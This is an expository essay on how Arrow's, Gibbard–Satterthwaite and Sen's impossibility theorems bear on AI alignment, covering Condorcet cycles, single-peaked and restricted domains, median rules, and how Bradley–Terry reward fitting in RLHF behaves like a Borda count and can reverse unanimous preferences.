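# Escaping impossibility results in AI alignment by restricting domains or accepting approximation

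## What an impossibility theorem rules out

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no procedure can satisfy every requirement on a stated list for every input in a stated class. The best-known examples come from social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Kenneth Arrow published the founding result in 1951, and in the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite each proved a companion theorem about dishonest voting. Economists and philosophers then spent decades working out which assumptions they could relax and what they would lose by doing so. More recently, researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, have proved impossibility theorems about language models and the methods used to train them.

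### A cycle among three raters

Suppose a company asks three people to rank three chatbot answers to the same question, from best to worst:

- Rater 1: A, B, C
- Rater 2: B, C, A
- Rater 3: C, A, B

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences are not, because a group that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Whichever answer the company picks, two of the three raters prefer the same alternative. Economists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

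The company could of course use some rule other than majority voting on pairs. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters that shows how much then depends on the rule:

| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | A | A | B | C | C |
| Ranked second | B | C | C | A | B |
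| Ranked third | C | B | A | B | A |

The majorities again form a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Three established rules pick three different winners from these ballots. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then wins. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority, A over B, so B wins.

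If the company withdraws A, the Borda ranking of B and C reverses. B now beats C by 13 to 10, although no voter has changed their mind about either.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow began from properties that people might want in a rule and asked which rules have them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
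- *Social ordering.* The output is a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto.* If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The collective ranking of A against B depends only on how individuals rank A against B.
- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no one person whose preferences always become the group's.

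With three or more options and a finite group of at least two people, no rule meets all five.

The usual proof examines how small a decisive group of raters can be. A group is decisive if the collective ranking puts one answer above another whenever all its members do, whatever the other raters think. Weak Pareto makes the set of all raters decisive. Suppose we split any decisive group of two or more raters into two camps. One camp ranks the answers A, B, C, the other ranks them B, C, A, and everyone outside the group ranks them C, A, B. These rankings form the same cycle as before, and unrestricted domain requires the rule to handle them. Both camps put B above C, so the collective ranking does too. If it also puts A above C, the ABC camp has prevailed over everyone else on that pair. If it puts A level with C or lower, then A is also below B, and the BCA camp has prevailed over everyone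 else on that pair. By independence, the winning camp would prevail on its pair whenever the raters split the same way on it.

Control over one pair then extends to every pair. Suppose the ABC camp can force A above C. Let its members rank the answers A, C, B, and let everyone else put C first. The collective ranking puts A above C because the camp forces it, and C above B by unanimity, so it must put A above B. The outsiders were free to order A and B either way, so the camp controls that pair too, and similar steps cover the rest. The smaller camp is therefore decisive and can be split again in the same way. After finitely many splits, the decisive camp is a single person, who is a dictator.

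The proof fails if raters never hold the cyclic combination of rankings, because the splitting then cannot start. Single-peaked preferences rule out that combination. With such preferences, the options lie on a line and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow's theorem assumes honest ballots. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that choose a single winner instead of a full ranking, and adds the requirement that the rule be strategy-proof, meaning that no participant can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Any strategy-proof deterministic rule that accepts every combination of rankings and can select at least three different options is a dictatorship.

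The 23-voter election can be manipulated. C wins by one point under the Borda count, but nine people rank B first and C second. If one of them moves C to the bottom of their ballot, C drops to 24 points and ties with B, so B wins if the tie-break favours it. If two of them do this, B wins outright. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* lists the same behaviour as a hazard of training AI on human feedback, because annotators may label strategically if they expect certain labels to lead to better outcomes for themselves.

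### The parts of an impossibility theorem

Both theorems consist of a list of demands plus some conditions that are easier to overlook. The demands are choices. Arrow described his as "value judgments", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and he recognised that a rule need not always satisfy all of them. One of the conditions is the domain, the set of inputs on which the demands must hold. Arrow wanted a wide domain because a group picks its voting rule before it knows what people will want, and the less it knows, the more combinations of preferences the rule has to handle.

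The theorems also require their conditions to hold exactly. A rule that violates independence in one combination out of a billion still fails Arrow's test, and a rule fails the Gibbard–Satterthwaite test if any voter can gain by lying, however small the gain. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem further assumes that the rule is deterministic, so the same ballots always yield the same winner and the rule may not draw lots. Arrow allowed rules to use only rankings, not the strength of preferences, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

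A designer can loosen any of these conditions, but each change raises a separate mathematical question, and the impossibility may well survive. For example, Gibbard's version of the theorem covers ballots of any kind, including numerical grades, and the result barely changes: either one person dictates, or only two outcomes are possible, or a participant's best ballot sometimes depends on what the others do. Allowing small gains from lying (ε-strategy-proofness, under which nobody can gain more than ε) is a different change and needs its own analysis.

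Weakening other conditions can remove the impossibility, and independence is the one usually chosen. *Aggregation* describes a weaker version that lets the comparison of A with B also depend on how many options each person ranks between them. The Borda count satisfies this version along with unrestricted domain, Pareto and non-dictatorship. Conitzer and colleagues conclude more generally that, where only rankings are available, a rule that avoids dictators, oligarchies and vetoes has to give up full independence.

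Some ways of escaping an impossibility theorem are useless. If the domain contains only cases where all raters agree, copying any one rater's ranking gives the right answer, but there are no disagreements to resolve.

### Human feedback as a vote

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of training chatbots to be helpful and avoid harm. A language model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a function r that gives each answer a single score. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

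This procedure assumes that people are all judging the same underlying quality, with some noise. That is reasonable when they largely agree. When they want different things, the fitting step combines their conflicting preferences into one score per answer, which makes it a voting rule even if no one intended one. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show that, given unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by Borda score. An answer's Borda score here is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative from the candidate pool. The rankings match because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and the predicted rate rises with the answer's fitted score.

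With the three raters, each answer wins half of its comparisons, so all three answers get the same reward and the rewards don't show the cycle. With the 23 voters, C gets the highest reward, and training pushes the chatbot towards C although 13 of the 23 prefer B. This can happen even if nobody at the company has heard of Borda. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, a "hidden ballot box". RLHF thus gets past Arrow's theorem in the usual way, by violating independence, so the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the company happened to sample.

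### Two readings of the AI results

Political theorists have long disagreed about what Arrow's theorem means. William Riker took it to show that government by the will of the people is incoherent, while others replied that nobody could reasonably require all of its conditions at once. The dispute now extends to AI. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, Reddy reads Abhilash Mishra as suggesting that aligning an AI with a whole society is impossible. Reddy contrasts this with Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit, who hold that Arrow's theorem is no reason to abandon the goal entirely.

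*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes the broadest recent case for the pessimistic reading. Much of the case rests on results from computer science, including proofs that checking whether a sufficiently general program has a given property is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer on every input. Großmann grants that these are worst-case results and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, but argues that approximate alignment is not good enough at scale. A failure rate of one in a million means about a thousand failures over a billion conversations, and Großmann adds that a single failure may spread if AI systems can copy themselves. Großmann also argues that even well-aligned systems may do harm collectively, a problem that does not depend on the theorems and would remain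 even if developers found a way around them.

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) takes the opposite view, that every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule. Guo counts an impossibility result as a specification when engineers can compute its boundary from known features of the system, the proof quantifies the consequences of crossing that boundary, and there is a constructive rule for what to do instead. The thesis's main example is a reasoning depth beyond which accuracy collapses and the system should hand the task to an external tool. Guo measured this depth at 19 to 31 steps in twelve model architectures from GPT-2 to Llama 3.

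Guo counts Arrow's theorem as a forerunner with the same structure, which seems to claim too much. Anyone can check whether there are three options, but Arrow's proof doesn't measure the harm of dropping independence or show which condition to drop. Guo says a result whose only lesson is to avoid the problem entirely would weaken the thesis's position, and reports knowing of none in the areas covered. That leaves open how often the design rule is one anybody would want to follow.

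Großmann and Guo could accept the same proofs. They disagree about whether the people who deploy AI can do without the guarantee that a proof rules out. The answer may vary from theorem to theorem, because it depends on which assumption the proof uses, whether that assumption holds in practice, and what a designer loses by dropping it.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI that advises two opponents, a defender and an attacker, in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Its theorem has three demands: the advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, it leaves the attacker unable to work out his in at least one game, and it is public, because the AI cannot tell who is asking. These demands conflict when the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender, because he can read the same advice, derive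 her best strategy, and find his own from it by solving a set of linear equations. Any two of the demands are compatible, provided the attacker needs help to find his best strategy. The AI can advise the defender privately, publish advice that helps both sides, or give no advice.

The proof depends on the advice being public, but in practice it often is not entirely public. Developers already release some of their most capable models only to vetted organisations at first, and a chatbot could ask follow-up questions that a genuine victim would find easier to answer than an impostor. Mattsson and colleagues point out that attackers can invent a history or behave well until they get what they want, and that checking who users are reduces their privacy. Loosening the demand for helpfulness is less promising than it looks. A chatbot that refused to advise on a single game would technically meet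 the other two demands while still giving the attacker full help in every other game. Making all advice slightly inaccurate would hurt honest users too, and competition between developers discourages it.

Selective advice can do better when the players lack information rather than computing power. One of the paper's examples has four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation lets the defender win outright in two of them and the attacker in the other two. If the AI always announces the situation, the defender wins half the time, no better than without the AI. If it announces only the two situations that favour her, she wins three quarters of the time, even though the attacker hears the announcements too. However, finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard even in a restricted class of security games, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

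## Restricting voters' preferences

The oldest way around Arrow's theorem is to restrict its domain. Majority rule fails when voters' preferences produce a Condorcet cycle, so economists looked for kinds of preferences that never produce one and for settings where people might plausibly hold them.

### Preferences on a line

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black studied committees that vote on a quantity, such as a price or a tax rate, and expected their members' preferences to be single-peaked. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%. It would be surprising if this politician's second choice were 70% and third choice 40%.

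The same ordering of options along a line must work for everyone, but people may rank options on opposite sides of their favourite either way. Someone whose ideal answer is 30 words long may prefer 10 words to 40, or 40 to 10. But of any three options, nobody ranks the one in the middle of the line last. The three raters whose majorities cycled fail this test however the answers are ordered, because each answer is some rater's last choice.

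Suppose five raters want answers of 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90 words. The raters at 10, 20 and 30 all prefer 30 words to anything longer, and the raters at 30, 60 and 90 all prefer it to anything shorter. So 30 words, the median of the five ideals, beats every other length in a majority vote. Black's median voter theorem extends this argument to any odd number of voters.

The remaining majority preferences are consistent too. Suppose majorities preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, with B in the middle of the line. Any two majorities share at least one member, so somebody prefers both C to A and A to B. That person ranks B last, which single-peakedness forbids. (With an even number of voters, ties can cause trouble. A can tie with C and C with B even though everyone prefers B to A.)

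For an odd number of voters, majority rule on this domain therefore produces a proper ranking, and Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, show how Arrow's other conditions then all hold at once. But the domain is much smaller. With m options on a line, it contains 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings, which is 4 of 6 for three options but only 512 of about 3.6 million for ten.

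### Value restriction

Amartya Sen proposed a weaker condition in 1966. Preferences are value-restricted if every set of three options includes one that nobody ranks first among the three, nobody ranks second, or nobody ranks last. Single-peaked preferences qualify because nobody ranks the middle option last.

Other preferences also satisfy value restriction. Suppose two answers are serious and one is a joke, and every rater ranks the joke either first or last. Each of the three answers may be ranked last by some rater, so the rankings may not fit any arrangement of the answers along a line. Majority preferences still can't form a cycle, because nobody ranks the joke second. If majorities preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, any two of those majorities would share at least one rater. One rater would therefore have the ranking A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Each answer would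 then be ranked first by one of them, second by another, and last by the third, which value restriction rules out.

Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik later showed that this condition cannot be loosened further. If each voter may hold any ranking from a fixed list that includes the three cyclic rankings, some division of the voters among those three produces a cycle. Value restriction allows modestly more rankings than single-peakedness. Elkind and colleagues report that the largest value-restricted list has 20 rankings for five options and 45 for six, while the largest single-peaked list has 16 and 32.

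Structure among the voters can prevent majority cycles without structure among the options. If each pair of tax rates has its own income cut-off, with everyone below it preferring the higher rate and everyone above it preferring the lower, then majority preferences cannot cycle. With an odd number of voters, the majority ranking of all the rates matches that of the voter with the median income.

A reliable majority winner also reduces the scope for lying. Suppose A beats every other option, and a voter who prefers B to A considers submitting a false ranking. The majority that prefers A to B does not include this voter, so A still beats B whatever the voter submits, and B can't become the majority winner.

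However, the voter may be able to prevent any candidate from being the majority winner. If three people have the single-peaked rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, B, A, then B wins. If the third person submits C, A, B instead, the majorities form a cycle, and a tie-break might select C. The guarantee against lying holds only if false ballots must also stay in the restricted domain.

### Median rules

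In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) avoided this problem by having voters report only their favourite option, which is a single number and so cannot reveal or create a cycle.

With the median as the rule, the same five raters get answers of 30 words. The rater at 60 would like longer answers, but reporting 100 would change nothing, because three of the five reports would still be at or below 30. Only a report below 30 would move the median, and that would lower it. Under the mean, which is 42, exaggerating helps this rater. Reporting 100 raises the mean to 50, and reporting 150 raises it to exactly 60.

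The median is one of a family of rules. For n voters, the designer fixes n − 1 values in advance, which economists call phantom voters, and the rule returns the median of these values and the n real reports. Moulin proved that a rule on a given line is strategy-proof, Pareto-optimal and equally responsive to all voters exactly when it has this form. With five raters there are four phantoms, and on a scale from 0 to 100 words the designer could place them in various ways:

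| Phantom values | Outcome | How the rule works |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 30 | Ordinary median |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | Shortest ideal wins |
| 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40 | Default of 40 unless all five want longer answers, or all five want shorter ones |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 40 | Approximates the mean |

The evenly spaced phantoms in the last row give a result within two words of the true mean, and the rater at 60 still gains nothing by reporting 100.

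These rules resist exaggeration by ignoring how far away people's ideals are. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, call them uncompromising. If a voter's ideal lies to one side of the outcome, moving it anywhere else on that side doesn't change the outcome. The rater at 90 could want 900 words and the median would still be 30. Ignoring distance is a loss if a few people have much more at stake than the rest. Border and Jordan also prove that a strategy-proof rule of this kind can't be differentiable unless it is constant or dictatorial, which excludes any smooth averaging of what people want.

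### More than one dimension

Most decisions involve more than one dimension. For example, raters may care about both the length and the formality of an answer. The obvious extension of single-peakedness gives each rater an ideal point, a preferred combination of length and formality, and assumes that they prefer answers closer to it.

This is not enough to prevent cycles. Suppose three answers are at the corners of a triangle, with one rater near each corner, slightly clockwise of it. Each rater ranks the nearest answer first, the next one clockwise second, and the remaining one last, which gives the three cyclic rankings.

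On a line, one of any three options lies between the other two, and the restriction applies to that middle option. The corners of a triangle have no middle option, so people can rank them in all six ways. Other restrictions that look much stronger fail for the same reason. *Social welfare functions when preferences are convex, strictly monotonic, and continuous* (Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite, 1979) shows that Arrow's theorem still holds for choices about three or more public goods under three assumptions: people always want more of each good, small changes in a bundle never cause jumps in preference, and a blend of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of them. Economists routinely make these assumptions, which exclude a great many preferences.

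Three city budgets might each favour a different one of parks, roads and schools. Residents who meet all of the assumptions can still rank these budgets in any order, so by Arrow's theorem someone dictates how the three are ranked. Proofs of this type then use overlapping sets of three to show that the same person dictates the ranking of other budgets too. Le Breton and Weymark conclude in their survey that some version of Arrow's theorem typically holds on economic domains of interest, with single-peaked preferences on a line as the exception. Results are more mixed for rules that only choose from the available options without ranking them all.

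Zhou (1991) proved a similar result for strategy-proof rules in *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods*. When preferences are only known to be continuous and convex, any such rule for a decision with more than one dimension is dictatorial. A company could avoid this by letting raters vote on length alone, but it would then have to set the level of formality without them.

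Border and Jordan found a less drastic escape. Preferences are separable if a person's ideal on one dimension does not depend on what happens on the others, as when utility has the form

u(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₘ(xₘ),

with a single peak in each vⱼ. On this domain, a strategy-proof rule that respects unanimous ideals must decide each dimension separately, using a one-dimensional strategy-proof rule for each. The company could therefore take the median length and the median formality.

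The method depends heavily on separability. Suppose a rater's ideal answer is formal and 50 words long, but they would prefer 25 words if the answer had to be casual. Two other raters want casual answers, one of 10 words and the other of 90. The median answer will be casual whatever the first rater reports. If the first rater honestly reports 50 words, the result is a casual answer of that length, but they can get the 25-word casual answer they prefer by reporting 25 instead.

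A cleverer rule would not solve this problem. Border and Jordan consider utilities of the form −(x − p)ᵀA(x − p), where p is the voter's ideal point and the off-diagonal entries of the matrix A measure how the dimensions interact. If these entries may be even slightly different from zero, the only strategy-proof rules that respect unanimity are dictatorial. Such interactions are common. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the example of AI training criteria, where a very helpful answer may unavoidably carry some risk of harm.

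Even when preferences are separable, deciding issues one at a time can produce a result that every voter likes less than some alternative. Suppose one rater wants an answer to include a table, another wants a joke, and a third wants a list of sources. Each rater values their own feature at +3 and each of the others at −1. Every feature is rejected by two votes to one, although all three raters would prefer an answer with all the features (+1) to an answer with none (0).

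### How often majorities cycle

If cycles hardly ever happened, a designer might not need a restriction that rules them out. The usual benchmark assumes that each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. For three options and three voters, 12 of the 216 possible combinations are cyclic, or 5.6%. As the number of voters grows, the three majority margins (A over B, B over C, and C over A) approach a joint normal distribution in which each pair has a correlation of −1/3. A cycle occurs when all three margins have the same sign, and the probability of this is

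1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%.

The chance that no option beats all the others rises with the number of options, and is about 17.5% with four options and many voters.

Real electorates are unlikely to rank options at random. Random rankings leave every pair of options almost tied, so chance decides which way each majority goes. If a population leans even slightly towards a consistent majority order, the probability of a cycle in a random sample shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. But a large sample will almost certainly produce a cycle if the population is divided into three equal camps with the cyclic rankings.

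Elkind and colleagues cite five studies from 1970 to 1998 as suggesting that cycles are rare in real elections. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) cite later work that also suggests this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, but add that the literature as a whole had not yet accepted this conclusion.

### Whether real preferences fit a line

List and colleagues also tested whether discussion brings people closer to single-peaked preferences, using data from nine Deliberative Polls. In each poll, organisers interview a random sample of the public, invite them to spend a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts, and then interview them again. Participants ranked three to five options on each of thirteen issues, including energy policy in Texas, Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, and an airport in New Haven.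 The samples ranged from 132 to 343 people.

For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the most participants and measured the share whose rankings were single-peaked on it. On average, this share rose from 0.51 before the discussion to 0.61 after it. The change depended on how much attention the issue had already received:

| Prior public attention | Issues | Mean change in share |
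|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | 3 | +0.116 |
| High | 3 | −0.006 |

The biggest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on whether towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue. The options had a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

Participants' first choices became slightly more spread out on average, so people did not simply converge on the same answer. List and colleagues suggest that they instead came to agree on what the choice was about. In a debate about energy, for example, people might learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive of the three. They can then agree on this ordering but disagree about which option is best. Consistent with this, the share rose by 0.147 among participants who did well on factual questions at the end and by only 0.052 among the others.

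Most of the evidence comes from comparing the same people before and after discussion, so something else could have changed their minds. One experiment in New Haven makes this less likely. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first, and in each group the rise on revenue sharing came largely or entirely around the time that group discussed it.

Some line always fits a fair number of people, so the shares need careful reading. If nobody is indifferent between options, the best line fits at least two thirds of people when there are three options and one third when there are four. Three of the Texas polls on energy policy had four options and started between 0.37 and 0.41, barely above the minimum. After the discussions, about four in ten participants still didn't fit the best line for their issue, and no issue reached full single-peakedness.

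Even so, all thirteen issues had a majority winner both before and after the discussion. On its own this is mild evidence, since thirteen sets of random rankings would all have a winner about one time in ten. But List and colleagues also simulated a million sets of rankings and found that a winner becomes more likely as more voters fit a single line. Majority rule can work well even when many voters don't fit the line, as long as their rankings don't create a majority cycle.

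Strategy-proofness is less robust to departures from single-peaked preferences, because it requires that no individual voter can gain by lying. Suppose the rater at 60 wants either a full answer or a very short one, and so prefers 20 words to 30. This rater can gain by reporting 15, which moves the median from 30 to 20, even if the other four raters have single-peaked preferences.

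## Restricted domains in learning from human feedback

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concluded that no single voting rule can align an AI system with everyone through a democratic process. Mishra states the theorem with four axioms (Pareto, independence, transitivity and the absence of a dictator) but omits unrestricted domain, which the proof also needs. Mishra therefore implicitly assumes that any combination of rankings of chatbot answers is possible among raters.

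In Mishra's example, 30% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, 45% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Mishra uses these rankings to show that different voting rules can pick different winners, but they also form a Condorcet cycle: 55% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. If the domain were restricted to single-peaked preferences and the number of raters were odd, such a cycle could not occur, and majority rule would satisfy all four axioms.

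That assumption might be fair if raters judge only the length of an answer, but it is much less plausible when they compare whole answers, which also differ in tone, accuracy and political slant. Mishra also recommends that developers publish the voting rule they use. This is sensible regardless of Arrow's theorem, since the choice of rule can decide the winner.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Mishra's second argument uses a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen proved that no rule can work for all possible preferences while giving at least two people the final say over one private matter each and never choosing an option that everyone likes less than some alternative.

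Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. If each man decides whether he reads the book, "nobody reads" beats "Prude reads" and "Lewd reads" beats "nobody reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", which completes a cycle.

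Mishra's version has two raters and three chatbot statements about a political party: it is fascist, it is not fascist, and it's complicated. The first rater ranks them complicated, fascist, not fascist. The second ranks them not fascist, complicated, fascist. Mishra argues that respecting the raters' rights puts "not fascist" above "complicated" and "complicated" above "fascist", and that this is inconsistent with Pareto. But this order is the second rater's own ranking, so it reverses no preference that both raters share. The example would work if the second rater ranked them fascist, not fascist, complicated. Both raters would then prefer "fascist" to "not fascist", and that preference would form a cycle with the same two rights.

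Sen's theorem relies on people having preferences about each other's private matters. If Prude and Lewd each cared only about their own reading, there would be no conflict. Similarly, if users cared only about their own answers, a developer could give each user the answer they prefer, which would respect everyone's rights without reversing any unanimous preference. Mishra mentions a student who does not want to encounter language they consider racist, and a chatbot could accommodate that student without changing what it tells anyone else.

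Mishra's advice to align systems narrowly with particular groups of users is in effect a restriction of this kind. It has a drawback, because people care what chatbots tell others, for example about a political party or about making weapons.

### Borda scores and near-duplicates

RLHF gets past Arrow's theorem without a restricted domain, because Bradley–Terry fitting with free scores ranks answers by Borda score and so gives up independence. Let P(y ≻ y′) be the share of people who prefer answer y to answer y′, and let D be the distribution from which the company draws answers to compare. The fitting minimises the loss

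−E[P(y ≻ y′) log σ(r(y) − r(y′))],

with y and y′ drawn from D. Setting its derivatives to zero gives the match between predicted and actual win rates on which the Borda result rests. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity back to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929.

Independence fails because the Borda score depends on D. In the earlier election with 23 voters, C had 25 points, B had 24 and A had 20. Suppose the company also samples two paraphrases of C, and the voters are indifferent between the three versions. Each version then gets half a point per voter against each of the others. B now has 50 points, each version of C has 48, and A has 36. The highest reward has moved from C to B, although no voter's preferences have changed. Language models produce many paraphrases of their most likely answers, so this could easily happen in practice.

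Halpern and colleagues describe a partial remedy by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang, who weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it. Near-duplicates therefore split one weight between them, and adding another barely changes the rewards if people have similar preferences about similar answers. The developer still has to decide what counts as similar, and adding or removing a dissimilar answer can still change the order of the others.

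### Restricting what the model can output

Developers have much more control over what a model can output than over what people want. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) extends Arrow's theorem to cover restrictions on outputs. In its framework, there are many issues, such as prompts, each with N possible outcomes. A mechanism receives a random sample of people's rankings on random issues and must return a ranking of the outcomes for every issue. The complete set of returned rankings must belong to an allowed class, such as the policies that a language model can learn.

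Qiu requires three things, each with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially as the sample grows:

- *Pareto.* If two allowed outputs differ only in the order of two outcomes on one issue, and everyone prefers the first order, the mechanism does not return the second.
- *Independence.* If two populations divide in the same way between two outcomes, the mechanism puts those outcomes in the same order for both.
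- *Convergence.* If a population is not evenly split between two outcomes, the mechanism settles on one order for them and does not vary from sample to sample.

Dictatorship is already impossible because the samples are anonymous. Qiu's weak theorem shows that no mechanism meets all three requirements when N is at least three and every output is allowed. The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal blocs, each with a single ranking. No two outcomes can then tie, so convergence makes the mechanism deterministic in the limit, and Arrow's theorem applies.

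The strong theorem covers restricted outputs. Qiu calls the order "u above v" privileged on an issue if, whenever an allowed output ranks v above u, swapping the two gives another allowed output. We can draw an arrow from u to v for each privileged order. If the arrows on any issue form a cycle through three or more outcomes, the impossibility still holds. Privileged orders combine, so such a cycle lets some three outcomes appear in any order while everything else stays the same.

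In one of Qiu's examples, a jury ranks acquittal, community service and imprisonment for each of three defendants. The first stole $5,000, the second stole $50,000, and the third is charged with an unrelated fraud. If the jury may not treat the first defendant more harshly than the second, it can always make the first defendant's sentence more lenient but not always harsher. The arrows for that defendant run one way and form no cycle. No such rule limits the fraud case, so the jury can rank the three outcomes in any order, and this one case is enough to make the three demands incompatible.

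Restricting outputs therefore helps only if the restriction applies to every prompt. It also weakens independence and convergence, which now apply only to pairs of outcomes that are privileged in both directions. A company that hard-coded one ranking for every prompt would satisfy all three axioms while ignoring everyone's preferences. Qiu suggests that language models' learned tendencies, such as treating similar cases alike or falling back on a default, usefully restrict their outputs, but adds that these tendencies are probabilistic and less clear-cut than the jury's rules.

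Qiu shows that no mechanism works when there is a cycle. When there is no cycle, Qiu shows only that at least one allowed class with those arrows has a mechanism that works. Whether every such class has one is still open, so the no-cycle result is weaker than Qiu's description of the cycle condition as "necessary and sufficient" suggests.

The problem is easier when each issue has only two outcomes, because independence is then satisfied trivially. Choosing the allowed output that agrees with the largest number of sampled opinions comes close to the best possible result. The sample must grow roughly in proportion to the flexibility of the allowed class and to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Qiu treats the comparison labels used in AI training as two-outcome issues. But if several comparisons involve the same prompt, the three raters' cycle becomes three yes-or-no issues, and no ranking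 of the answers can follow the majority on all three.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

In practice, reward models cannot give every answer its own free score. They calculate scores from features of the answers, which lets them judge answers that nobody has rated. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. Each answer c has a list of d features x_c, and its reward is the weighted sum

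r(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩ = θ₁x_c1 + … + θ_dx_cd.

They assume that every person's ranking also comes from some set of weights. This restricts both people's preferences and the model's outputs.

With one feature and three answers, only two rankings are possible, one the reverse of the other, so majorities can't cycle. With two features, cycles are possible again, as with the three answers at the corners of a triangle. Restricting rewards to linear functions can also make Bradley–Terry fitting reverse a unanimous preference, which it never does with free scores because the Borda count never does. Ge and colleagues proved this, and proved the same for a broad class of convex loss functions.

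*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a small example with one voter and three answers. With numbers chosen for convenience, the answers have features A = (1, 0), B = (0, 0) and C = (−0.1, 0.1), and the voter's weights are (0.5, 1). The voter values A at 0.5, C at 0.05 and B at 0, so ranks them A, C, B. The reward model's weight vector must have length 1, and training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss over the three comparisons.

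The best weights are about (0.998, 0.055). They give A a reward of 1.00, B a reward of 0 and C a reward of −0.09, so B is now above C. Their total loss is about 1.34, while any weights that put C above B have a loss of more than 1.49. This happens because A is far from both B and C, so a large first weight reduces the loss on two of the three comparisons. B and C are close together, so ordering them correctly reduces the loss very little.

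Without the limit on length, a single voter would cause no trouble, because training could scale up the voter's own weights indefinitely. Disagreement among voters imposes a similar limit. A large difference in reward between two disputed answers lowers the loss for one side and raises it for the other, so training settles on moderate differences. In the construction by Ge and colleagues, a majority and a minority disagree about most pairs of answers. Those disputes largely determine the weights, which then rank two nearly identical answers in the opposite order from the one everyone agrees on.

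Hundreds of raters will rarely be unanimous, so a reward that fails to respect unanimous preferences may matter little with that many raters. But Hollender and Kraiczy suggest treating principles as the voters, as in constitutional AI, where written principles guide the comparisons. Two or three principles often agree, and an answer could then get a higher reward than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

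#### Richer models and better data

A more flexible reward model does not remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy construct a failure case for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree k, using three voters and k(k + 1) + 2 answers (4 for linear rewards, 8 for quadratic). Two of the voters want more of feature x and the third wants more of feature y. On almost every pair, the answer with more x has less y, and the best-fitting reward is close to −x − y, which agrees with the majority on all of these disputed pairs. In one other pair, the second answer is a near-copy of the first with slightly more of both features, so all three voters prefer it, but the fitted reward gives it a lower score.

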